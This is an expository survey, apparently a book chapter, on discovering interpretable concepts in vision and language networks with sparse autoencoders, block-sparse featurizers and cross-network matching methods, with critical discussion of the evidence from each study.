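*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse dictionaries to Olshausen and Field, who applied the idea to natural images in 1996. Their algorithm learned small edge detectors at different angles, similar to those in the primary visual cortex. Around 2023, several groups used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract interpretable features from language models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) then applied SAEs to GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), where polysemantic units had been a major obstacle to studying the network filter by filter.

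Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the number of units they covered. For training data, Gorton took activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Activations are weak at most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, so Gorton sampled positions with strong activations more often. To interpret a latent, Gorton used synthetic images and photographs from ten levels of activation, because the strongest examples alone can be misleading.

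One latent in the second layer detects brightness gradients. The unit that contributes most to it is number 44, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise. The SAE divided this unit's responses among several latents, which detect brightness gradients at different angles, colour contrast and more complex edge patterns. In layer mixed3b, a unit that prefers boundaries with fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

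The curve detectors allow the most direct comparison with earlier work, because researchers had already studied these units in detail. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched known units, and others responded to orientations that no single unit covered. Each of these extra detectors is a combination of units, so inspecting every filter in the layer would not have revealed them.

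Another unit, 359, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into two single-curve latents and one that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that this double-curve latent was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ. In these, the double-curve latent had a lower maximum activation and the single-curve latents had higher ones. This suggests that the double-curve latent was at least partly a product of the training settings.

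Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and offers examples rather than a systematic test. The SAEs for the last two layers each covered only one *branch*, a group of filters of the same size. Gorton assumed that features would mostly stay within a branch, but later experiments showed that many are spread across several, so these SAEs may have missed some features. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) continues this work in layers mixed4a to mixed4e and reports examples of specialised branches in each layer.

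### Larger dictionaries for vision transformers

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five image networks. One of these, DINOv2, supplied over 250 million activation vectors per pass through the data. SAEs suit datasets this large because they can learn from small batches, and a trained encoder calculates each code in a single step.

The table compares dictionaries of 2,000 entries for DINOv2. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the entries of two dictionaries from different runs, under the best possible matching of entries. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the dictionary, and convex NMF builds each entry as a weighted average of real activation vectors.

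| Method | Variance rebuilt | Stability |
|---|---:|---:|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues suggest that the TopK result means, roughly, that about half the concepts reappear in a second run and the rest are new. But the average would be the same if every entry had a counterpart that was only moderately similar. In one example, the closest match in another run to the second most important latent for "rabbit" had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

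Their remedy is to keep the dictionary close to the data. They first use k-means to reduce all the activation vectors to 32,000 centres, the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ,

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of centres. (W here belongs to the dictionary, not the encoder.) Λ allows a small deviation, because the centres don't include the most extreme activation vectors. Without Λ, the method is an *archetypal SAE*, and with it a *relaxed* one.

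The relaxed version is about as stable as the older factorisations and reconstructs the data almost as well as a TopK SAE. But some of this stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, every dictionary entry starts at a k-means centre, so runs that share their centres start with the same dictionary.

In another test, the researchers made collages of four objects, drawn from a set of between 9 and 20, and checked whether each object had a latent that detected it. Average accuracy on DINOv2 was 94 per cent for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81 per cent for the TopK version. If all objects are equally common, a latent that never activates is right for 56 to 80 per cent of images, because each object is missing from most collages. The TopK result is therefore weak and the archetypal one quite good. But the dictionary had as many entries as there were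 objects, and nobody knows the right number of entries for a real network.

On ordinary photographs, the relaxed SAE learned latents for the shadows of dogs, for the edges of petals, and for barbers but not their clients. In their later study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that classifying an image relies on latents that respond away from the object, outlining objects relies on boundary latents, and judging distance relies on latents for three families of visual cues.

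### Attaching words to latents

An SAE returns numbered latents, so someone still has to name them. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) does this automatically for CLIP, the pair of networks that CLIP-Dissect also uses. It trains an SAE on the vectors that CLIP gives to images. Since CLIP places images and text in the same space, each latent's direction Dᵢ can be compared with the vector t(w) of every word w in a vocabulary. The latent gets the closest word:

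name(i) = argmax cos(Dᵢ, t(w))

The activations of the named latents then become the only inputs to a linear classifier, so a user can see which words contributed to a decision. Once assigned, the names can be reused for other datasets. According to *Discover-then-Name*, the latents had consistent meanings and mostly suitable names. But the method gives every latent the nearest word, even if that word is far away or the latent has no clear meaning. It also needs activations that share a space with text, which the middle layers of an ordinary classifier don't provide. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids a separate SAE by making CLIP's own vectors sparse during training, which also preserves the link between images and text.

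Lanza and colleagues used a language model that can also read images to name latents in another such model. For each latent, the naming model received the five samples that activated the latent most. Each sample included an image, with its inactive parts blacked out, and the accompanying question and answer. They tested the visual names by checking whether CLIP ranked the right name first for a latent's images. It did for 45 per cent of latents, compared with 15 per cent for an earlier method without the questions.

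This comparison probably favours the new method, because it produced only about 600 visual or mixed names to choose from, against 1,391 for the earlier one. The test also reused the images from which the names came. Of the 5,000 latents that Lanza and colleagues examined, about 2,100 received no name.

### Why a latent may not be a concept

A small error and a sparse code don't ensure that each latent represents one concept. In the toy layer, rebuilding P5 takes an activation of 2.83 from the cat entry and 2.83 from the car entry, a total of 5.66. If we add a third entry for "cat on a car", in the direction (1, 2, 1) and scaled to length 1, that entry alone rebuilds P5 with an activation of 4.90. The error is zero either way, so the composite entry gives a lower penalty whenever the dictionary has room for it.

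TopK doesn't penalise the size of the activations, so if K is 2, using two entries is as good as using one. But in a real image, other concepts also take up some of the K places, and using one composite entry instead of two leaves a place free. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) lists this problem, called *composition*, among the known faults of SAEs.

The composite entry also changes what the other latents mean. It saves activation on P5 only if the cat and car latents stay at zero for that patch, which they can do, for example, by reading the difference between channels 1 and 3. The cat latent then detects P1 and P2 but misses the cat in P5. Its strongest examples would all show cats, so a person would name it "cat" without noticing the exception. In a related fault, *absorption*, a specific latent activates in place of a general one in some cases,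 as a latent for Siamese cats might do with the latent for cats.

In *feature splitting*, a single latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A "cat" latent might become several, for different breeds or poses. The extra latents reduce the reconstruction error because the activation vectors of cats are not all exactly parallel. Splitting can reveal useful distinctions, as with the fur boundaries in GoogLeNet, but it means that the number of concepts depends partly on the size of the dictionary, as it does on K in k-means.

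### Putting the pieces back together

One experiment grouped the latents that were active in an individual image. Its SAE had 81,920 latents for CLIP's 1,280-dimensional image vectors, and about a quarter of the latents never activated. An image activated about 60 latents on average, and several of these often represented slightly different aspects of the same thing. The experiment clustered the directions of the active latents by k-means, giving more weight to latents with higher activations. It used as many clusters as possible while keeping the sum of activations in each cluster at or above a threshold τ. For example, if an image's activations add up to 60 and τ is 20, there can be at most three clusters.

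The experiment then changed whole groups at once and passed the altered vectors to an image generator. These changes could adjust parts of a picture that are hard to describe in a prompt. But each group is specific to one image, like the neuron groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and the evidence consists of selected examples.

Hierarchical dictionaries are meant to prevent the fragments from forming. A *Matryoshka* SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, reconstructs each activation vector several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger parts that contain the smaller ones. The first entries therefore have to stay general, while later ones can add detail. Another type uses *matching pursuit*, which picks the best entry, subtracts its contribution, and then picks another to describe the remainder. Jerpelea and Ananthram object that matching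 pursuit encourages a new form of composition.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Some fragments can't be merged into a single direction. Suppose a layer represents the angle θ of a curve as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so two entries at right angles reach only a quarter of the circle, but four spaced 90 degrees apart can reach all of it. At 45 degrees, the two nearest entries need activations of 0.71 each, which sum to 1.41. A separate entry for 45 degrees would need an activation of only 1. Because the penalty grows with the sum of activations, it favours ever more entries, for the same reason that it favoured "cat on a car".

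TopK also leads to many entries if it allows only one per curve. The error can reach 38 per cent of the vector's length with 8 evenly spaced entries, but no more than 9 per cent with 36. Each of the 36 entries would cover only a narrow range of angles, so none would represent orientation by itself.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem in general. A *manifold* is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface, and a *concept manifold* is one along which a concept varies. They say that an SAE *captures* a manifold M if one small group S of latents can rebuild every point on it:

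‖a − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢDᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every a in M

The group may contain no more latents than the dimensions the manifold occupies, and ε is the permitted error. An SAE may instead *shatter* the manifold, with different latents covering different parts of it. Under *dilution*, many overlapping latents are active at once and no small group is enough.

In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, capture worked best when K was about 4. The researchers then trained SAEs of five types, including Matryoshka SAEs, on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over these types, rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions, which points to dilution. Among the latents that represented years, some responded to a particular final digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to a decade.

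#### Regrouping by joint activity

Latents that cover different parts of the same manifold need not point in similar directions, so clustering their directions can fail. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by when they are active, using the *Ising model* from physics. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted the probability of each pattern of activity:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

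Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j, given the activity of all the others. Latents in a captured manifold tend to be active together and have positive links, while those in a shattered manifold tend to exclude each other and have negative links. The method therefore looks for groups with strong links of either sign.

As a check, the researchers took three latents each for colours, days of the week and temperatures. The Ising links clearly separated the three groups, as did the probability that one latent is active given another, but similarity of direction did not. This test was very small, with only nine latents, all chosen beforehand. On a full dictionary, the method recovered groups for colours, temperature and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which covered uncertainty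 in scientific texts. They still call regrouping a workaround because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear. Their tests on a real network covered only language.

### Blocks instead of single directions

Fel and colleagues build the grouping into training. Their *block-sparse featurizer* divides the code into blocks of b numbers and keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖. Each block has b directions in the dictionary, so a concept is a subspace. As in MCD, the block's length gives the concept's strength. The individual numbers can be negative, so two of them are enough to represent a circle.

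They applied the method to GoogLeNet's curve detectors and found a block that was active for curves of every orientation. It had 16 dimensions, but 89 per cent of its variation followed three simple patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times as a curve turns through a full circle. They conclude that the detectors Gorton found are slices of one continuous concept, and that the large number of SAE latents comes from the SAE rather than the network. This seems reasonable for the SAE latents, but GoogLeNet's own units also divide the circle into separate ranges, so the division is partly a property of the network.

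In the transformer DINOv3, one block followed the amount of sunlight on an object. The researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models under a moving artificial sun, and the block's length followed the known brightness at every height of the sun. This is good evidence for a continuous concept, because the researchers controlled the lighting and the response didn't depend on the object. MACO images of different points within another block changed gradually from leafy cabbage to cauliflower.

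#### A second test

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the method on artificial data with 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curves or surfaces. The scores measure how well the best-matching latent, group or block rebuilt each feature, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Features occur independently | Some features occur together |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
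| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovered much of the structure, but it did worse when features tended to occur together, because joint activity no longer meant that two latents belonged to the same feature. The blocks didn't have this problem, but they still split some features, usually between two blocks. Making overlapping blocks compete during selection raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77 to 90 per cent in the harder dataset. Jerpelea and Ananthram report that most features in DINOv3 and CLIP remained divided among several blocks. Both artificial datasets consist of sums of lines, curves and surfaces, as the method assumes, so good results on them don't show that real networks are organised this way.

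### Discrete directions or continuous regions?

The case for discrete directions is strongest when people want a list of concepts. A direction is simple to visualise, label or remove, and its activation is easily interpreted as the strength of the concept. Many SAE latents seem to have a recognisable subject, such as barbers or the edges of petals. A continuous concept is harder to list, although "curve" could be a single item with an angle attached.

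Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work on concept manifolds and blocks, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". The evidence is strong for a few concepts. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from one day or colour to the next, the model's answers also changed gradually. In vision, orientation and lighting vary continuously in the world, and the blocks follow them closely. It would be surprising if a network represented either as a set of unrelated items.

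It is less clear how common such concepts are. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, say that most concepts in vision models seem to have two to four dimensions. They base this on the *stable rank* of the blocks in DINOv3, which is the total squared size of a block's codes divided by the part along its strongest direction. A block using only one direction has a stable rank of 1. The average was about 3, even when each block had room for 16 dimensions. Descriptions of the activations were also shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, partly because naming one block takes less information than naming several separate latents.

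But a block can also have several dimensions because it contains several concepts. A two-dimensional block could hold the cat and car directions of the toy layer, although neither concept is continuous. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial data, one three-dimensional block sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated straight-line features. They tried blocks of different sizes, but training failed to assign the features to suitable ones. A high stable rank therefore doesn't establish that a concept is multi-dimensional without a check that the positions within the block form a meaningful range, as in the lighting experiment.

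The view that concepts are regions around typical examples draws on how transformers calculate. An attention head, the part of a transformer that passes information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the model adds its heads' outputs together. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest that a patch's activation vector could combine a position near "rabbit" among animals, one near "brown" among colours, and one near "fluffy" among textures. Someone could still list "rabbit", "brown" and "fluffy" as separate concepts, but the boundary between "rabbit" and a neighbouring animal would be gradual.

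## Finding the same concepts in networks of different architecture

Many of the methods described so far run on more than one kind of network, but that doesn't show that a concept found in one network also exists in another. If an SAE trained on DINOv2's activations has a latent for shadows, and so does one trained on GoogLeNet's, someone still has to check that the two latents respond to the same thing.

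All the matching methods below compare units or concepts in two networks by their values on the same images. Each row of one network's activation matrix describes the same image as that row of the other's, so the values can be compared row by row. Comparing the two directions themselves won't help, because channel 55 of one network doesn't correspond to channel 55 of another, and the two layers may have different numbers of channels.

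### Pairing units by their responses

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of nearly the same design as AlexNet on ImageNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The researchers took two of these networks and correlated every unit in a layer of one with every unit in the same layer of the other, over all validation images and positions. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so two units can match perfectly even if one's responses are ten times larger than the other's.

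Suppose a second network has also processed the five toy patches. Its channel X responds only to cats, with values 20, 10, 0, 0 and 20, and its channel Y responds only to cars, with values 0, 0, 20, 10 and 20. Channel 1 of the toy layer has a correlation of 1 with X, and channel 3 has a correlation of 1 with Y. Channel 2, which responds to both cats and cars, has a correlation of only 0.61 with each. Channel 2 therefore has a mediocre match if each unit is paired with its most correlated partner, and no match if partners can't be shared, because X and Y are already paired with channels 1 and 3.

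In the real networks, 17 per cent of the units in the first convolutional layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The figures for the second to fifth layers were 37, 63, 92 and 75 per cent. Most units in the third to fifth layers therefore had no close counterpart, even though the networks had the same architecture and training data. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar pairs in the first two layers.

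A unit without a partner may still represent something that the other network spreads over several units. Channel 2, for example, is exactly (X + Y)/10. Li and colleagues therefore trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from the units in the other, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. On average, the map used 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Its predictions were poor in the later layers, even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why.

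They also clustered the units of two networks together by applying spectral clustering to one matrix of all the correlations within and between the networks. One group contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. Some other groups contained units from only one network.

In a paper published in 2015, Li and colleagues grouped features automatically, without labels, and matched the groups between networks. However, the clearest examples are edges and colours from the first two layers, and the researchers chose the initial number of groups themselves, 40 for the first layer and 100 for each of the others. The most important limitation is that the networks all had the same architecture. Li and colleagues left comparisons between different architectures to future work.

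#### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extends the pairing of units to very different networks. Five of them analyse images: three ResNet-50s, trained with class labels, with captions and without either, and two vision transformers. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into an image. The procedure pairs one GAN with several of the networks that analyse images:

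1. Generate 1,600 images with the GAN and record the feature maps of all its units as it does so.
2. Feed the images to another network and record its feature maps, again in all layers.
3. Enlarge the smaller maps so that sizes agree, and calculate the correlation between every pair of units over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
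5. Repeat this for the other networks, and keep the GAN units that have a partner in every one of them.
6. Put two of these matched sets in the same group if their GAN units are among each other's closest matches within the GAN itself.

If each unit could have only one closest match, the fourth step would remove channel 2 in the toy example, because X is closer to channel 1 and Y is closer to channel 3. The last step deals with networks that have several units for one concept.

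The method typically found about 50 concepts in a set of images. For ImageNet's "tench" class, whose images often show an angler holding the fish, these included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. Because the method needed no labels, it could find properties that would be missing from a list of objects. The researchers also used the GAN to interpret concepts, by searching for new images in which its unit had the same activation map as the matched unit in another network. In one case, the results showed that the shared concept was the colour red rather than a hat.

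The results come close to what was missing in 2017. The concepts are discrete, and the method finds them without labels in convolutional networks, transformers and generators. But the researchers named the concepts themselves by looking at examples, and 50 concepts is a small number for networks with thousands of units. The method also compares single units, so it can miss a concept that is spread over several units in one of the networks. One match looks spurious, too. A unit in the GAN and a unit in a ResNet-50 both responded to dogs' tongues, but in a picture with no visible tongue, both were active where the tongue would normally be.

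#### Matched units in larger networks

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues counted such units in much larger models. Their language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) and had between roughly 100 million and 30 billion weights. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through each pair of models and kept two units only if each was the other's closest match. For images, they compared units in three families of vision transformers with units in diffusion models that generate an image in one step. The earlier method had failed on diffusion models, which the 2023 researchers blamed on the many steps those models took.

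The number of matched units R grew with the total number of units x according to a power law,

R = cx^α,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls to 40 per cent of what it was. The matched units also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. This may help to explain why Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that randomly chosen units were no easier to understand in larger networks.

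Dravid and colleagues suggest that a network's most useful features each have their own unit, which makes those units easy to match across networks. Less useful features share units, in mixtures that differ from network to network. A mathematical model based on this idea reproduces the power law, but it assumes that the usefulness of features also follows a power law. Other explanations might also fit the counts.

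Two checks make it unlikely that the matching procedure creates the trend. Untrained networks had very few matches, and their number did not grow systematically with network size. The trend also disappeared when the researchers scrambled the pairing of inputs between the two models. The study provides less evidence about architecture than *Rosetta Neurons*, because its models are all transformers or close relatives.

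### Aligning concepts found separately

One can run a discovery method on each network and match the results, rather than comparing units. In the toy layer, the codes for the cat direction are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 2. A network with a thousand channels would also give five numbers per concept for these patches, so the codes are comparable even though the directions aren't. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) applies this approach to vision transformers. The method breaks down the similarity of two networks by concept, whereas standard measures summarise it in a single number.

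#### A comparison of 162 networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 hybrids. Each network processed 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. The researchers took the activation vector a from the last layer before the output and calculated how similar each pair of photographs i and j was to the network:

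Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Rotating the activation space leaves all distances unchanged, so it makes no difference which units a network happens to use. They then approximated S by a matrix W multiplied by its own transpose,

S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a candidate concept, or *dimension*, and lists how strongly each photograph expresses it.

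For every pair of networks, an algorithm found the best one-to-one matching of their dimensions. A dimension's *universality* is its average squared cosine similarity with its partners in the other networks. Two lists without negative numbers nearly always have some similarity. In the toy layer, for example, the codes for cats and cars have a squared cosine similarity of 0.20 only because both concepts occur in P5. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the order of the photographs to estimate chance similarity, then rescaled the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

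The scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network typically had an agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below what the method could have detected. Most networks had both widely shared dimensions and dimensions that hardly recurred in other networks.

Crowd workers looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common object, idea or appearance in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. In 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a meaning, and sometimes an appearance too. Individual raters agreed with the majority only about two thirds of the time, but this hardly matters given such a large contrast. Matching concepts between networks may therefore help filter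 out candidates that people won't recognise.

Looking only for concepts that networks share would be a poor way to find everything a network represents. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse W then reproduced the similarities. The size of this drop was almost unrelated to how widely the dimension was shared across networks, so dimensions specific to one network contributed about as much as shared ones.

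Comparing 64 networks that had all learned to classify ImageNet photographs helps isolate the effect of architecture. Average universality did not differ significantly between architectures in this group. Architecture could still matter, since the group included only six MLP-Mixers and three hybrids, and the confidence interval allows architecture to account for up to 29 per cent of the variation.

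The training task had a clearer effect, at least in one family of ResNet-50s that had learned different tasks from the same images. The average score for each kind of task was between 0.05 and 0.12, while the median for all the networks was 0.22. Within the family, networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, which fits their results, but the task evidently matters.

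The universal dimensions also matched human judgements better. When people had to pick the odd one out of three objects, the more universal half of each network's dimensions predicted their choice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent by chance. The difference is consistent but small. The photographs show everyday objects, and most of the networks were designed for tasks useful to people, so agreement might be lower for more unusual images or networks.

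#### A round trip between Gemma and Llama

Rumbelow matches regions of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, without calculating any correlations. Exemplar Partitioning anchors each region to an activation vector from a known prompt, so one can follow that prompt into the other model:

1. Take a region in Gemma and the prompt that produced its exemplar.
2. Run the prompt through Llama and find the region that contains its activation vector.
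3. Take the prompt that produced this Llama region's exemplar and run it through Gemma.
4. Count a match if its activation vector lies in the region where the trip began.

Rumbelow ran the same 2,352 prompts through both models, half of them harmful requests and half benign, and took the activation vector of each prompt's last token. The table gives the percentage of Gemma's regions that completed the round trip, averaged over all pairs of layers. It includes results for the models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

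| Gemma regions | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| All regions | 34.5% | 32.4% |
| Regions with only harmful prompts | 18.7% | 43.9% |

These percentages need a baseline, because larger regions make the test easier to pass. If each model had only one region, every trip would succeed. Rumbelow therefore randomly re-paired the prompts between the models while leaving the regions unchanged. At the layers where the tuned models best separated harmful from benign prompts, 25 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions completed the trip. Across 2,000 shuffles, the average was 2.89 regions and the maximum was 11.

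This is strong evidence that the agreement for these regions isn't due to chance. But Rumbelow reports the shuffled comparison only for harmful regions, so it is unclear how far the 34.5 and 32.4 per cent for all regions exceed chance. The test is also quite narrow, because each trip depends on just two prompts. Two regions can match even if most of their other members differ, and a region can fail because an unusual prompt came first and became its exemplar.

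### One dictionary for several networks

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* avoids a separate matching step by training one SAE on several networks. Each network i has its own encoder, with weights Wᵢ and bias bᵢ, and its own dictionary Dᵢ, but all of them use the same code Z:

Z = TopK((Aᵢ − bᵢ)Wᵢ)

Âⱼ = ZDⱼ

The code from any network must rebuild the activations of every network. At each training step, the computer picks one network i at random, encodes its activations for a batch of images, and minimises

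loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZDⱼ‖.

The sum includes network i itself. To save time and memory, each step updates only the encoder and dictionary of network i.

For the toy layer and the second network with channels X and Y, a perfect universal SAE needs two latents. The cat latent has the direction (1, 1, 0) in the first dictionary and (10, 0) in the second, and the car latent has (0, 1, 1) and (0, 10). The code (2, 2) for P5 rebuilds (2, 4, 2) in one network and (20, 20) in the other. The first latent is the same concept in both networks by construction, so the concepts don't need to be matched afterwards.

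The researchers trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2; SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and one trained on ImageNet labels. The experiment therefore tests agreement between training methods more than between architectures, although the objective does not rule out convolutional networks.

#### How much the networks share

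The networks could partly rebuild one another's activations, though each rebuilt its own best. To find latents common to all three, the researchers first compared how often each latent was active in each network. They summarised this with an entropy score, which is 1 if a latent is active equally often in all three and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1. A second group scored around 0.6, close to the score of a latent that is active equally often in two networks and never in the third (ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63).

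A latent could be equally common in all three networks but respond to different patches in each, so a stricter measure is the share of its activations that occur on the same patch in all three. For roughly the 100 most important latents this share was 50 to 80 per cent, but it declined for less important ones. The overall figures were 27 per cent for DINOv2, 33 per cent for the ImageNet transformer and 34 per cent for SigLIP. So the networks seem to share a core set of latents, but many others often do not activate on the same patches in all three.

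*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that the most important latents are the most universal, with a correlation of 0.89 among latents that are often active in all networks at once. Part of this correlation may come from the measures themselves, because importance depends on a latent's average activation and universality here is a count of joint activations. A latent that is active on many patches will tend to score highly on both.

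The researchers then compared the universal dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on one network at a time. Only 23 to 38 per cent of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They take this to suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But ordinary TopK SAEs also differ considerably from one run to the next, as Fel and colleagues found for DINOv2. A fair comparison would need the overlap between two ordinary SAEs of the same size as a baseline.

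#### Comparing pictures of one latent

A shared latent can be used to synthesise an image of the same concept for each network. Images made this way with MACO showed recognisable curves, crosses, keypads and round objects. Simple patterns were larger in DINOv2's images than in the others. One latent responds to brown grass in photographs, but some networks' images for it also contained birds. The latent may therefore represent slightly different things in different networks, even though it has the same number in the dictionary.

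Latents specific to one network can also be informative. Some latents active only in DINOv2 responded to lines converging in the distance, to scenes tilted left or right, and to the top faces of boxes. Such responses are plausible for a network that learned by comparing different views of the same image, but the evidence consists of selected examples.

A related method, the *crosscoder*, also trains one dictionary for several sets of activations. Researchers first used it to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, and Rumbelow cites 2026 work that extends it to models with different architectures.

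#### Images and text in one network

A similar question arises within a single network that processes more than one kind of input. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a language model that can also read images. They trained one SAE on its image patches and text tokens and examined whether sharing a dictionary is enough to give a latent the same meaning for both. They did not match concepts between architectures.

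In an ordinary SAE, a latent for a visual concept such as a park bench might also be active on patches of grass. The new method first groups neighbouring patches that the transformer's attention links strongly. It then adds two penalties to the SAE's training. One encourages a latent to be active throughout a group, and the other encourages different groups to use different latents.

In layer 15, the average overlap between latents and coherent image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some improvement was to be expected because the penalties push latents to fill whole regions. The effect on text is more interesting because the penalties apply only to image patches. In layer 5, the share of latents whose visual and verbal explanations agreed rose by 4.3 per cent. Other language models wrote those explanations and judged whether they agreed, so people need to confirm such a small gain. Liao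 and colleagues tested only one model, which had already been trained to relate images to text.

### Agreement without shared computation

These matching methods treat similar responses to the same inputs as evidence of a shared concept, but two networks can respond similarly for other reasons. If every cat in the test photographs is lying on a sofa, a cat detector in one network and a sofa detector in another will have nearly the same responses. Shuffling the photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the correlation is real. The dogs' tongues in *Rosetta Neurons* may be a milder case, where the networks detect the place a tongue usually is.

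If cats and sofas usually appear together in the photographs, a universal SAE could learn a single latent that stands for the cat in one network and the sofa in the other, since this would reconstruct both sets of activations accurately. Separating the two requires photographs of cats without sofas and sofas without cats, rather than more photographs of both together.

Shared training data causes a different problem. In ImageNet, for example, nearly all the "basketball" pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected show a player's jersey. Any network trained on these images could learn the same association, whatever its architecture. If we found a jersey concept in ten such networks, we would learn something about ImageNet, but we wouldn't have made ten independent discoveries. Li and colleagues' four networks were all trained on ImageNet, as were four of the five image-analysing networks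 in *Rosetta Neurons*.

The checks with untrained networks show that agreement depends on training, but not whether it comes from the visual world in general or from a particular collection of pictures. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with cluttered scenes instead of photographs centred on one object, and the ranking of the networks by universality stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.81. They also compared seven transformers of the same design, trained on different large collections of captioned web images, and found that their universality varied less than in random sets of seven networks. This suggests that the exact collection matters little, although large web collections probably contain similar kinds of picture. In a separate group of four networks, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 and those trained on varied objects about 0.10, so a sufficiently different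 collection may well matter.

Two networks can match perfectly on well-chosen images and still calculate a concept differently. Any of these methods would pair Geirhos and colleagues' rigged feather unit with an ordinary feather detector in another network, although the other network has no counterpart to the fooling circuit behind the rigged unit. This may not matter for a list of concepts, since both units detect feathers in photographs. But applying an explanation of how one network works to another would require comparing the circuits themselves, or at least changing the concept inside each network and checking that the outputs change in the same way.

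## Testing whether discovered groups are recognisable, stable and used

A discovered group may recur in several networks without meaning anything to people, or be easy to recognise without affecting a network's output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into components, describing what each component does, and testing the descriptions. If a description fails its test, the description may be wrong or the network may have been split badly.

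Researchers can test whether people recognise the discovered groups, whether repeating the method finds them again, and whether the network uses them. The toy layer shows why no single test is enough. Suppose again that the cat score is channel 1 minus half of channel 3. Channel 2 is completely stable because it is a column of the matrix, but it mixes cats with cars, and the cat score doesn't depend on it. SVD returns "cat plus car" on every run, and that direction affects the cat score, but it is also a mixture. K-means on the scaled rows gives recognisable groups of cats and cars, but it may put P5 with the cats in one run and with the cars in the next.

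### The intruder test and the prediction test

In the intruder test, people look for the one example that doesn't belong to a group. Researchers have used it to evaluate ACE, CRAFT and several other methods. A high score shows that the group's members have something visible in common.

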